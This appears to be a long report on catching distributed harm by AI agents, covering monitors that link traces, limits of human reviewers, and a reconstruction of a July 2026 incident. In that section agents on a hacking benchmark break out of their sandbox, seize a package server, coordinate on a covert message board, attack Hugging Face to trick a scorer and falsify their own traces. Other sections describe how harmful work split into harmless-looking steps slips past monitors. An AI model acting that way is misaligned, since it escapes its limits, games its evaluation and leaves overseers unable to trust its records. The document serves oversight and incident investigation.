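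However, theft might be easier to detect than a coding mistake. The money has to go somewhere, so an auditor can start from the payment and ask who gained. The agent's recorded reasoning might reveal its aim, whereas an agent can't record a mistake it doesn't know it made. A long scheme also gives reviewers several chances to notice something. The participants had only minutes and little at stake, and they improved markedly after one round of feedback, so trained fraud investigators might do much better.

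The objections are strongest for a reviewer who already has a reason to be suspicious. It is easy to ask who gained from a payment once someone has questioned it, but the supplier payment matches a real order and a confirmation on file. Having several chances to notice helps only if at least one step looks odd. It is reasonable to expect detection to be worse in routine review than in these experiments, though they can't show by how much. In the supplier example, suspicion starts after the money has gone, when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

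## Linking actions that look harmless one by one

Someone could catch the supplier fraud before the real supplier complains by connecting the day 2 and day 9 entries, which are evidence of fraud only when read together.

### Why judging each action alone fails

Suppose a person or a monitor scores each action using only that action's record. If honest and fraudulent work produce the same kind of record, both get the same score, and the best possible score is the share of such records that belong to a fraud. For example, if a company's agents change 500 supplier addresses a year and one change is part of a fraud, each change should score 0.2%. The company can investigate all 500 or none. A cleverer judge couldn't do better, because nothing in the record distinguishes the fraudulent change from the other 499.

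Combining the scores of individual actions doesn't reveal the harm either. Suppose that in both March and April the agent enters one new contact address and accepts one change of bank details, confirmed from the address on file. In March the two entries concern different suppliers, but in April they concern the same supplier, so the confirmation comes from the address the agent entered. A judge that treats all suppliers alike gives the same two scores in both months, so the total, average and maximum are the same even though only April contains a violation.

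Stein and colleagues express this with a distinction from computer security. Let R be the collection of recorded traces. An ordinary rule defines a set Φ of acceptable traces, and R complies if every trace in it is acceptable:

R ⊆ Φ.

A *hyperproperty* instead defines a set H of acceptable collections, and R complies if the collection as a whole is acceptable:

R ∈ H.

A judge that reads one trace at a time, or one action at a time within a run, can check only whether R ⊆ Φ.

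*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) described the problem earlier, calling distributed harm *sequentially contextual*. The researchers wrote 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud and harassment. They then gave leading models a sequence of harmless-looking subtasks and asked whether the user meant harm. The models were right up to 86% of the time, so a monitor that sees the whole sequence can often infer its purpose.

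They did much worse when the sequence also contained unrelated harmless subtasks. This matters for real logs, because 11,996 of the office agent's 12,000 actions have nothing to do with the fraud. Changing the prompt or combining several models didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 86% is out of date, but it's still worth testing whether unrelated work makes them worse at monitoring.

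### The number of combinations

If single actions aren't enough, a reviewer could compare them in pairs. A run of n actions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which for the office agent is

12,000 × 11,999 / 2 = 71,994,000,

or about 72 million. At one second per pair, checking them all would take 20,000 hours, roughly ten years of full-time work. Only six of the pairs consist of two records from the witness set. To see all four records together, the reviewer would have to find one group among about 860 trillion.

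Software can compare pairs far faster than a person, but it also makes mistakes. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless pair in 100,000, the reviewer would get about 720 false alarms from this one run.

In practice, reviewers can compare only records that have something in common. If the 12,000 actions concern 400 suppliers, with 30 actions each, comparing actions only within each supplier leaves 174,000 pairs, about 400 times fewer. This requires joined logs, and it misses any harm that links two suppliers, such as payments to both that go to the same bank account. To find that, reviewers would have to group the records again by bank account, so they have to guess what the harm will look like when they choose how to group the records.

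### How much a clue is worth

Several weak clues might seem as good as one strong link. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, shows why they usually aren't. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the clue if there is fraud divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. A clue with a ratio of 2 is twice as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, so it doubles the odds of fraud.

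Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 9,999. A reviewer notices four clues: the supplier recently changed its address, the invoice came early, the amount is just under a limit, and someone sent the confirmation late at night. If each clue doubles the odds, they rise to 16 to 9,999, a probability of only about 0.16%.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
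|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| Four clues that each double the odds | 16 | 0.16% |
| Ten clues that each double the odds | 1,024 | 9% |
| The agent entered the address that confirmed the bank details | 5,000 | 33% |

The reviewer would need 14 such clues before fraud became more likely than not. The last row concerns a relation between two records, which has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 if, for example, it appears in half of fraudulent payments and in one honest payment in 10,000. That alone raises the probability that someone is stealing to about one in three, which easily justifies a phone call to the supplier. Even if no one is stealing, the relation already proves that the payment broke the company's rule.

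These numbers are invented, and the likelihood ratio of 5,000 depends heavily on how rarely honest work at the company produces the same link. If agents there routinely update contact details, the link might appear in one honest payment in 100, which would reduce the ratio to 50 and the probability of fraud to about 0.5%.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent, both among fraudulent payments and among honest ones:

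P(E₁, …, Eₙ | F) = P(E₁ | F) × … × P(Eₙ | F),

and the same with "no fraud" in place of F. A common cause breaks this assumption. When one company buys another, the supplier's address, contact, bank and invoice layout may all change in the same week. If four clues always appear together, they are worth one clue, and the probability of fraud is 0.02% instead of 0.16%. The reviewer would make a similar mistake by multiplying the 5,000 by another 2 for the recent change of address, since the agent's entry *was* the change of address.

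Dependence can also make two clues stronger together than separately. For any clues A and B,

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A).

Suppose an agent's change of address is as common in honest work as in fraud, so its likelihood ratio, LR(A), is 1. A confirmation from the address on file is also equally common in both, so LR(B) is 1. If a reviewer assumed the two actions were independent, the pair would count as no evidence of fraud. But a confirmation from the address *that the agent has just entered* could have a likelihood ratio in the thousands. When harm is distributed, the actions together are stronger evidence than their separate ratios imply, so adding up weak suspicions can miss it.

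Before searching, a reviewer also has to decide which relation to look for. A one-in-10,000 coincidence would turn up about 7,200 times among 72 million pairs, so a reviewer who searches for anything odd will find many coincidences.

People don't instinctively weigh evidence this way. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If agent reviewers do the same, they will give too much weight to a payment that someone approved at midnight and too little to the name in the directory log.

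### Searching a collection of traces

Stein and colleagues built Meerkat, a system that searches for witness sets across many traces. They tested it on collections of either 120 or 600 traces, each including six related requests that together served a harmful aim involving cyberattacks or dangerous biology. An AI model wrote both the harmful and the harmless requests.

Meerkat first turns each trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that traces about similar things get similar numbers. It uses these numbers to sort the traces into groups and subgroups. An AI agent then receives the traces, the groups and the safety rule, which is written in ordinary language. The agent looks over the groups, opens the ones that seem suspicious, compares the traces inside them and proposes witness sets. It then scores each trace on how likely it is to belong to a witness set, and gives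 a verdict on the whole collection.

Stein and colleagues measured the results with *average precision*. Imagine reading the traces from the highest score to the lowest. Each time you reach one of the six related traces, you note what share of the traces read so far are related ones, and at the end you average the six figures. A perfect ranking scores 1. A monitor that gave every trace the same score would get 0.05 with 120 traces and 0.01 with 600. The table gives the results when every method used the model Qwen3.5:

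| Subject and collection size | Judging each trace alone | Agent without groups | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 120 traces | 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.837 |
| Cyberattacks, 600 traces | 0.011 | 0.456 | 0.098 |
| Biology, 120 traces | 0.054 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Biology, 600 traces | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.142 |

With 600 traces, judging each trace alone was no better than giving them all the same score. The other two methods did better because they could compare traces. It is less clear that Meerkat's grouping helped, since the agent without groups did almost as well on biology and far better on the larger cyberattack collections. For the two models tested in all four settings, another method beat Meerkat in four of the eight comparisons. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, Meerkat scored only 0.015 on the larger biology collections.

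Even with the better scores, a reviewer would have a lot to read. If one in ten of the traces on a list belonged to the witness set, the reviewer would read about 60 traces instead of 600 to find all six. These traces are short requests, though, and one trace from an office agent could take weeks to read. Every collection also contained a harmful set, so the scores don't show how often Meerkat would raise a false alarm over a harmless collection.

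A separate comparison tested the idea of adding up weak suspicions. Stein and colleagues took the scores from judging each trace alone and combined them with Bayes' rule. In the larger cyberattack collections, average precision fell from 0.036 to 0.020, because most traces had scored zero and the harmful ones mostly looked like the harmless ones. They then gave each group of similar traces its own score c, based on such things as its size and how alike its members were, and combined it with the trace's score p:

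new score = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c).

A trace that scores zero on its own is now treated as suspicious if its group is. Grouping raised average precision to 0.130 and also improved on the raw scores in the other three settings. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the relation between records matters more than the number of weak clues.

On one hard case, using about 13 times as much reasoning raised the share of runs that ranked the traces better than chance from 10% to 50%. There were only ten runs at each level of reasoning, and ranking better than chance is a weak standard. If a company ran such a search once and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that there was no harm.

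When one trace contains the whole violation, searching across traces adds much less. On a test of agents that secretly pursue a second task, judging each trace alone scored 0.84 and Meerkat scored 0.86. A company therefore can't use a monitor's results on ordinary misbehaviour to predict how well the monitor would find distributed harm.

Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on real traces from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of agents that work through a computer's command line. It found that the entry's scaffold had given the agent the correct answers to at least two tasks. When the researchers substituted a comparable entry's results for every run that mentioned the file involved, the top entry fell to 14th place. Some of this evidence was visible within single traces, though, so the finding doesn't show that Meerkat can find a four-part fraud.

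### Linking activity while it happens

Meerkat searches existing traces, so the money may be gone before it finds the harm. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that links activity across user accounts as it arrives. Some researchers worked on both systems.

An ordinary monitor first scores each new request. The system then compares the request with a summary of each existing group of similar requests and adds it to the closest group or starts a new one. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one operation. Comparing requests with group summaries takes far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of requests. With 300 groups, for example, 12,000 requests would need at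 most 3.6 million comparisons instead of about 72 million.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic, using cybersecurity exercises in place of real attacks. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the linking monitor caught between 81% and 87% of harmful operations while refusing 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% at a similar rate of false refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the linking monitor caught 66% and the other monitor caught 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Both monitors would probably catch a smaller share in real traffic, where harm is much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

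The monitor that judged conversations separately did much better here than in Stein's tests, partly because the standard was easier. An operation counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. One refusal may be enough to interrupt an attack, but it doesn't give an investigator the witness set.

Both systems group text by similarity of meaning, which suits requests that share a technical subject but might work badly for the supplier fraud. A change of address resembles other changes of address, and a payment resembles other payments, so the four records could end up in four different groups. Grouping by supplier would put them together. Neither study tested this kind of office work, so a company would have to test which grouping works on its own records.

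### A real operation made of ordinary-looking tasks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

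The group's software gave the agents separate technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also presented the work as defensive security testing. The agents that carried out a task did not have the wider context, and a monitor that scored one task at a time would not have it either.

Anthropic reports that the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so the evidence came from the activity as a whole. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, often several per second, whereas the supplier fraud consists of four actions in 18 days. Monitoring for unusual volume could catch the attack and still miss the fraud.

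After detecting the operation, Anthropic took ten days to map it, and banned accounts as it identified them. It had records of the sessions and a specialist team that used Claude to analyse the data, but it could see only the use of its own models. The case confirms that people divide harmful work in this way, but it can't show how common this is, because operations that nobody linked together are missing from the record.

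### What a reviewer can hold in mind

Even if a monitor or a lucky search puts all four records in front of one reviewer, that person still has to work out how they fit together. Doing so relies on working memory, the small amount of information that people keep active while thinking. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts its limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Psychologists still debate the number, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared models that set it at four and at seven. The supplier fraud has four records, but each contains several details, such as a date, a supplier, an address and an account.

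People seem to find it harder to remember how items are linked than to remember the items. In one study, people memorized word lists of different lengths and were then tested on one word from the list (Oberauer, 2019, *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*). They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong answer was usually another word from the same list and very rarely a word that hadn't been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. A reviewer might similarly remember seeing a new address and a change of bank details that morning, but not that both concerned supplier 4471.

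People also struggle to reason about many facts that depend on each other. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. They became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

The problem in that experiment was designed to be hard to break into parts, whereas a reviewer with the four records on screen can check one link at a time. For example, the reviewer can match the sender of the email to the address in the directory, then match the bank details in the email to the payment. Notes and a good display remove most of the burden on memory, but only once the reviewer knows which records to compare. When the records are a week apart, the reviewer has to recall the earlier one from long-term memory or search for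 it.

### Changes too slow to notice

Some distributed harm builds up gradually, with no separate steps to link. An agent's spending on computing might rise by 2% a week, which looks like normal variation but nearly triples the weekly bill in a year.

People can miss large changes that happen gradually, even when they are paying attention. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed 198 people a cartoon couch whose colour slowly changed, without telling them that it could, and 78% did not notice. When asked what colour the couch was at the end, they tended to choose one from earlier in the sequence. On average, their answers shifted by only about a third as much as the colour had. The error grew as the change went on, which suggests that people blended what they saw with what they had just seen.

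In a smaller laboratory version, 12 people who knew what the task involved judged the colour many times, but their answers were still biased towards the past. So warning reviewers that an agent's behaviour may drift might not be enough.

Watching a colour change over seconds or minutes is very different from reading about an agent's work over weeks. The participants couldn't look back at the original couch, as a reviewer can look up last year's spending. The comparison is most relevant to a reviewer who judges each week's spending against the week before, because each new figure then becomes the norm for the next. It doesn't explain why someone would miss the change of address in the supplier example, which happened all at once.

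### Shifts and teams that each see one part

A run that lasts three weeks will probably have more than one reviewer. If three people split the entries at random, the chance that the same person sees both the day 2 and day 9 entries is one in three. The chance that the same person sees all four entries, and so has all the evidence, is one in 27.

Psychologists study this situation with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which a group must combine what its members know to reach the right answer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A is clearly better, with six strengths and three weaknesses, while candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. But each judge knows of only two strengths and all three weaknesses for A, and all three strengths and only two weaknesses for B. Each judge therefore prefers B, and the group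 can discover its mistake only by putting all the facts together.

Groups rarely link facts that are split among their members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when their members held different information than when everyone had all of it. One common explanation is that people mention and repeat the facts that everybody already knows. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but they did not necessarily bring out more of what only one member knew.

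In the supplier example, all the reviewers may know that the supplier is real and that the company owes it money, but only one knows that the agent changed the address. The participants in these experiments discussed the decision together, whereas reviewers on different shifts may never talk about the supplier. A handover note could mention the day 2 entry, but only if the person who saw it thought an ordinary change of address was worth writing down.

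## Reconstructing an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the same part of its network since May, and Hugging Face had a detailed record of the break-in within days, but neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Both companies and a group of outside investigators have published accounts, which makes this an unusually well-documented attempt to work out what a large number of agents did.

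### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. They were not supposed to communicate with each other.

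The order of events below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet | – |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop | – |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of Artifactory | – |
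| 7 July | Security tests restart | – |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board and collect Hugging Face credentials | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face; OpenAI lists no alert | Staff detect the break-in and lock the agents out |
| 16 July | – | The company discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is affected | – |
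| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop ExploitGym | – |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of them |

On 27 June, a security tool detected something probing OpenAI's research network, and responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't have to stop.

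The responders had found the cause of this alert but did not treat it as a reason to stop. They had enough time to read the records and did not need to connect distant ones to understand the alert. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Probing a network may have looked normal, since agents in a hacking test are meant to look for weaknesses. The decision is also hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

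On 5 July the evidence was stronger, because the agents had given themselves lasting administrator access to Artifactory. Responders took Artifactory offline, closed the security holes they knew about and brought up a new copy. The tests restarted on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time of the repair, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. If the leaders had known, they might have asked why the agents kept cooperating this way, as well as how to repair Artifactory.

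OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised OpenAI's report for lacking self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI had said in the report that it was focusing on technical lessons and reviewing its response to such incidents separately. But the report does not explain why people who knew about the behaviour let the tests continue, which is what reviewers elsewhere would most want to know.

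OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI knew what had happened when it made the estimate, and an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. A new rule may matter more, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, staff should have paused the run on 27 June, provided the alert counted as severe.

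### What each company could see

Hugging Face discovered the attack by correlating signals from its security systems, using an AI model to separate real signals from the daily noise. The break-in happened over a weekend, and the company locked the agents out on Monday 13 July. It later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

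In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents but could not identify the model behind them. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face's evidence came from its own servers and from a third party's computing sandbox, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while stopping the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

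A person who spent ten seconds reading each of those actions would need 49 hours. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log and reported that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but together they gradually opened a way in. In that respect the attack resembles distributed harm, but it was much easier to recognise than the supplier fraud because many of the actions were plainly hostile. Someone who read the right part of the log would have known that it was an attack, but not whose agents were carrying it out.

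OpenAI had the records needed to answer that, including the agents' reasoning and messages, and it knew which model each agent used and which test it was taking. But its staff didn't know that any of this concerned Hugging Face. This is the gap between victim and host that Chocron and colleagues describe. Identifiers in logs might have helped, but an agent that escapes through an unapproved route may not carry one.

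The companies could have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. By then, OpenAI held the agents' records and Hugging Face held the record of the damage. OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data, which was a reasonable question for a customer, but the answer couldn't reveal that OpenAI's own agents were involved.

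On 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. This alert wasn't about Hugging Face either, since agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found files that agents had kept in an account on another company's storage service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to its systems. When OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.

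The credentials served as a shared identifier, but they weren't conclusive on their own because two attackers could have obtained the same ones. OpenAI treated the match as making a connection possible. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to match on all three. It isn't clear how long Hugging Face had had the server name, or whether anyone could have recognized from the name alone that the server belonged to OpenAI.

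Once the companies compared credentials, they made the connection the same day, so the amount of data was not what delayed this discovery. They made the connection only because agents had gone on to set off an alert inside OpenAI. If the activity had ended on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing and reconstructing the attack when the two teams made contact.

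The divided evidence also led to different explanations of the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred from the actions it could see that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and that they mainly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. A log of their actions would look much the same whether they wanted the solutions or the scoring information.

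### Six days with 1,300 traces

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their investigation gives a rough idea of how much effort it takes to review a large incident.

| Material or resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
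| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |
| Traces | About 1,300, often many millions of tokens each |
| Investigators | 3 |
| OpenAI researchers they questioned in some depth | 9 |
| Computing credits used | About $400,000 |

The agents produced the messages in about five days. If each trace had only a million tokens, one person reading at a normal speed would need about 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours in total. Looking at each of the roughly 63,000 messages for ten seconds, without opening any of the files, would have taken 175 of those hours.

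The credits come to about $300 per trace, although they also covered analysing the messages and repeated passes over the same traces. OpenAI supplied the credits free and raised the limit on how much text the investigators' models could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. An outside group without such support could not have done the same work.

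### Tracing messages to their authors

Reading the messages alone would not have been enough. The main board started with the message "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for suggestions, but a reader could hardly guess this without seeing the agent's reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues therefore matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An AI model went through each trace in sections, picked out the five most important messages written and the ten most important read in each section, and summarised what each message meant in context. Software then paired each of these written messages with the occasions when other agents read it, so the investigators could follow a request from one agent to another and see what the second agent did about it.

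Matching also let them estimate how many of the relevant traces they had. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search every trace for the action that wrote each one. If a trace was missing, the agent would not find the actions that wrote its messages.

On the second visit, they had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages were about Hugging Face, and the search found which agents wrote only three of them. OpenAI looked more thoroughly and found six. It then tested about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to their authors. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. The search for known signs of the attack had therefore missed most of the agents' activity in it.

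For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym trace from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, 1,196 in all. Some of these were already in the earlier set. The investigators repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent responsible, but not the action | 6 |
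| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces recorded a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of only 100, the 93 messages are consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%. But a separate estimate supports the conclusion, putting the activity lost when agents' computing environments reset at 3% to 4%.

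This test measures coverage, which tests of a monitor leave out, and it used the board as the independent count. But OpenAI had chosen most of the traces because they mentioned the board. An agent that joined the attack without using the board could therefore be missing from both the traces and the sample, and the test would not reveal it.

### Putting actions in order

The traces had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody could be sure which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

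Wijk and colleagues filled the gap by finding places where a tool result happened to show the current time. Suppose the trace shows that step a happened at time tₐ and step b at time t_b. They estimated the time of a step k between the two as

tₖ = tₐ + (t_b − tₐ) × (k − a) / (b − a).

This assumes that every step took the same amount of time. To test it, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the neighbouring known times. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The known times tended to cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also provided exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

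That is accurate enough for a timeline of the attack, but not always for deciding which of two agents acted first. Hugging Face's record has an action every 22 seconds on average, so an error of one minute could easily reverse the order of two actions. One agent appeared to have altered its records before the message board existed. The investigators suspected that the recorded time was wrong, that the trace was out of order, or that the agent hadn't altered anything.

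### What the records left out

Most traces lacked some of the agent's activity, because of resets or because the trace ended early. Agents also communicated outside the main board, for example in other parts of Artifactory and on external services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents sent through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate was plausible but did not check it carefully.

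Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the traces, or about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but successful falsification would be hard to detect. Agents could also have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators considered this unlikely.

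According to their reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their traces and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running such a scorer. There was little evidence that the agents were trying to hide from people, but they didn't volunteer information. A search of all the traces found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents did.

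### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators couldn't read most of the material, so they delegated the analysis to AI agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The AI analysts searched all the traces twelve times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. They explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other analysts then read the top-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote reports.

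Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. A draft chart left out a large amount of data, and one analysis described nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, and a later search designed to find them still missed those made by the agent that had started the message board.

The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it routine diagnostics. The first analyst to describe this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. A human fraud investigator would probably have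 discounted that approval because it came from accomplices.

Spot checks were difficult because the investigators often needed a lot of context to understand a single message or piece of reasoning. The AI analysts reduced what would have been an impossible amount of reading, but their reports still ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and didn't necessarily highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages takes about 35 hours. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

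Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific case of deception, but the model had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and they weren't confident they would have detected a lie.

The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and produced more useful reports. They had seen many of the errors themselves, but no one tested this belief by giving people the same traces. They also judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They had to accept an account with some unknown errors, and they are less confident in it than in their findings about incidents small enough to investigate by hand.

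### The limits of the investigators' access

The investigators acknowledge most of the obvious criticisms of their access. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

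In reply, they stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data.

The agreed scope is a more serious limit. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The investigators also did not examine the training runs in May or what happened after 13 July. They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, but not why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the warnings. The published evidence on that question comes mainly from OpenAI.

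More access changed the findings. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI kept using the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time. After the sampling test showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a much more complete set. The investigators learned only then, on their third visit, that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own traces.

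## How long slow wrongdoing goes unnoticed

Hugging Face's staff noticed the July break-in within days, but much of that attack was plainly hostile. Wrongdoing that looks like ordinary work can go unnoticed for far longer. *Time to detection* is the time from the first harmful act until someone recognises the wrongdoing. The best figures are for wrongdoing by people, because too few agent cases are documented well enough to give a meaningful average.

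### Fraud by employees

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, in which the fraud lasted a median of 12 months before it was detected.

| Time since the fraud began | Share of cases detected by then |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% |
| 12 months | 56% |
| 18 months | 65% |
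| 24 months | 78% |
| 36 months | 87% |
| 60 months | 95% |

Billing schemes, in which an employee gets the company to pay false or inflated invoices, lasted a median of 14 months. They are probably the closest match to the supplier fraud.

These figures depend heavily on how ACFE collects its cases. Each examiner describes the largest case they investigated in the period, and ACFE counts it only if the examiner finished the investigation and was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. The median duration of 12 months may therefore be too high for detected frauds in general.

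Frauds that nobody has detected push the other way, because they are missing from the survey. Let F(t) be the share of detected frauds found within t months, and u the share of all frauds that nobody ever finds. The median time for all frauds, found or not, is the t at which

(1 − u) F(t) = 1/2.

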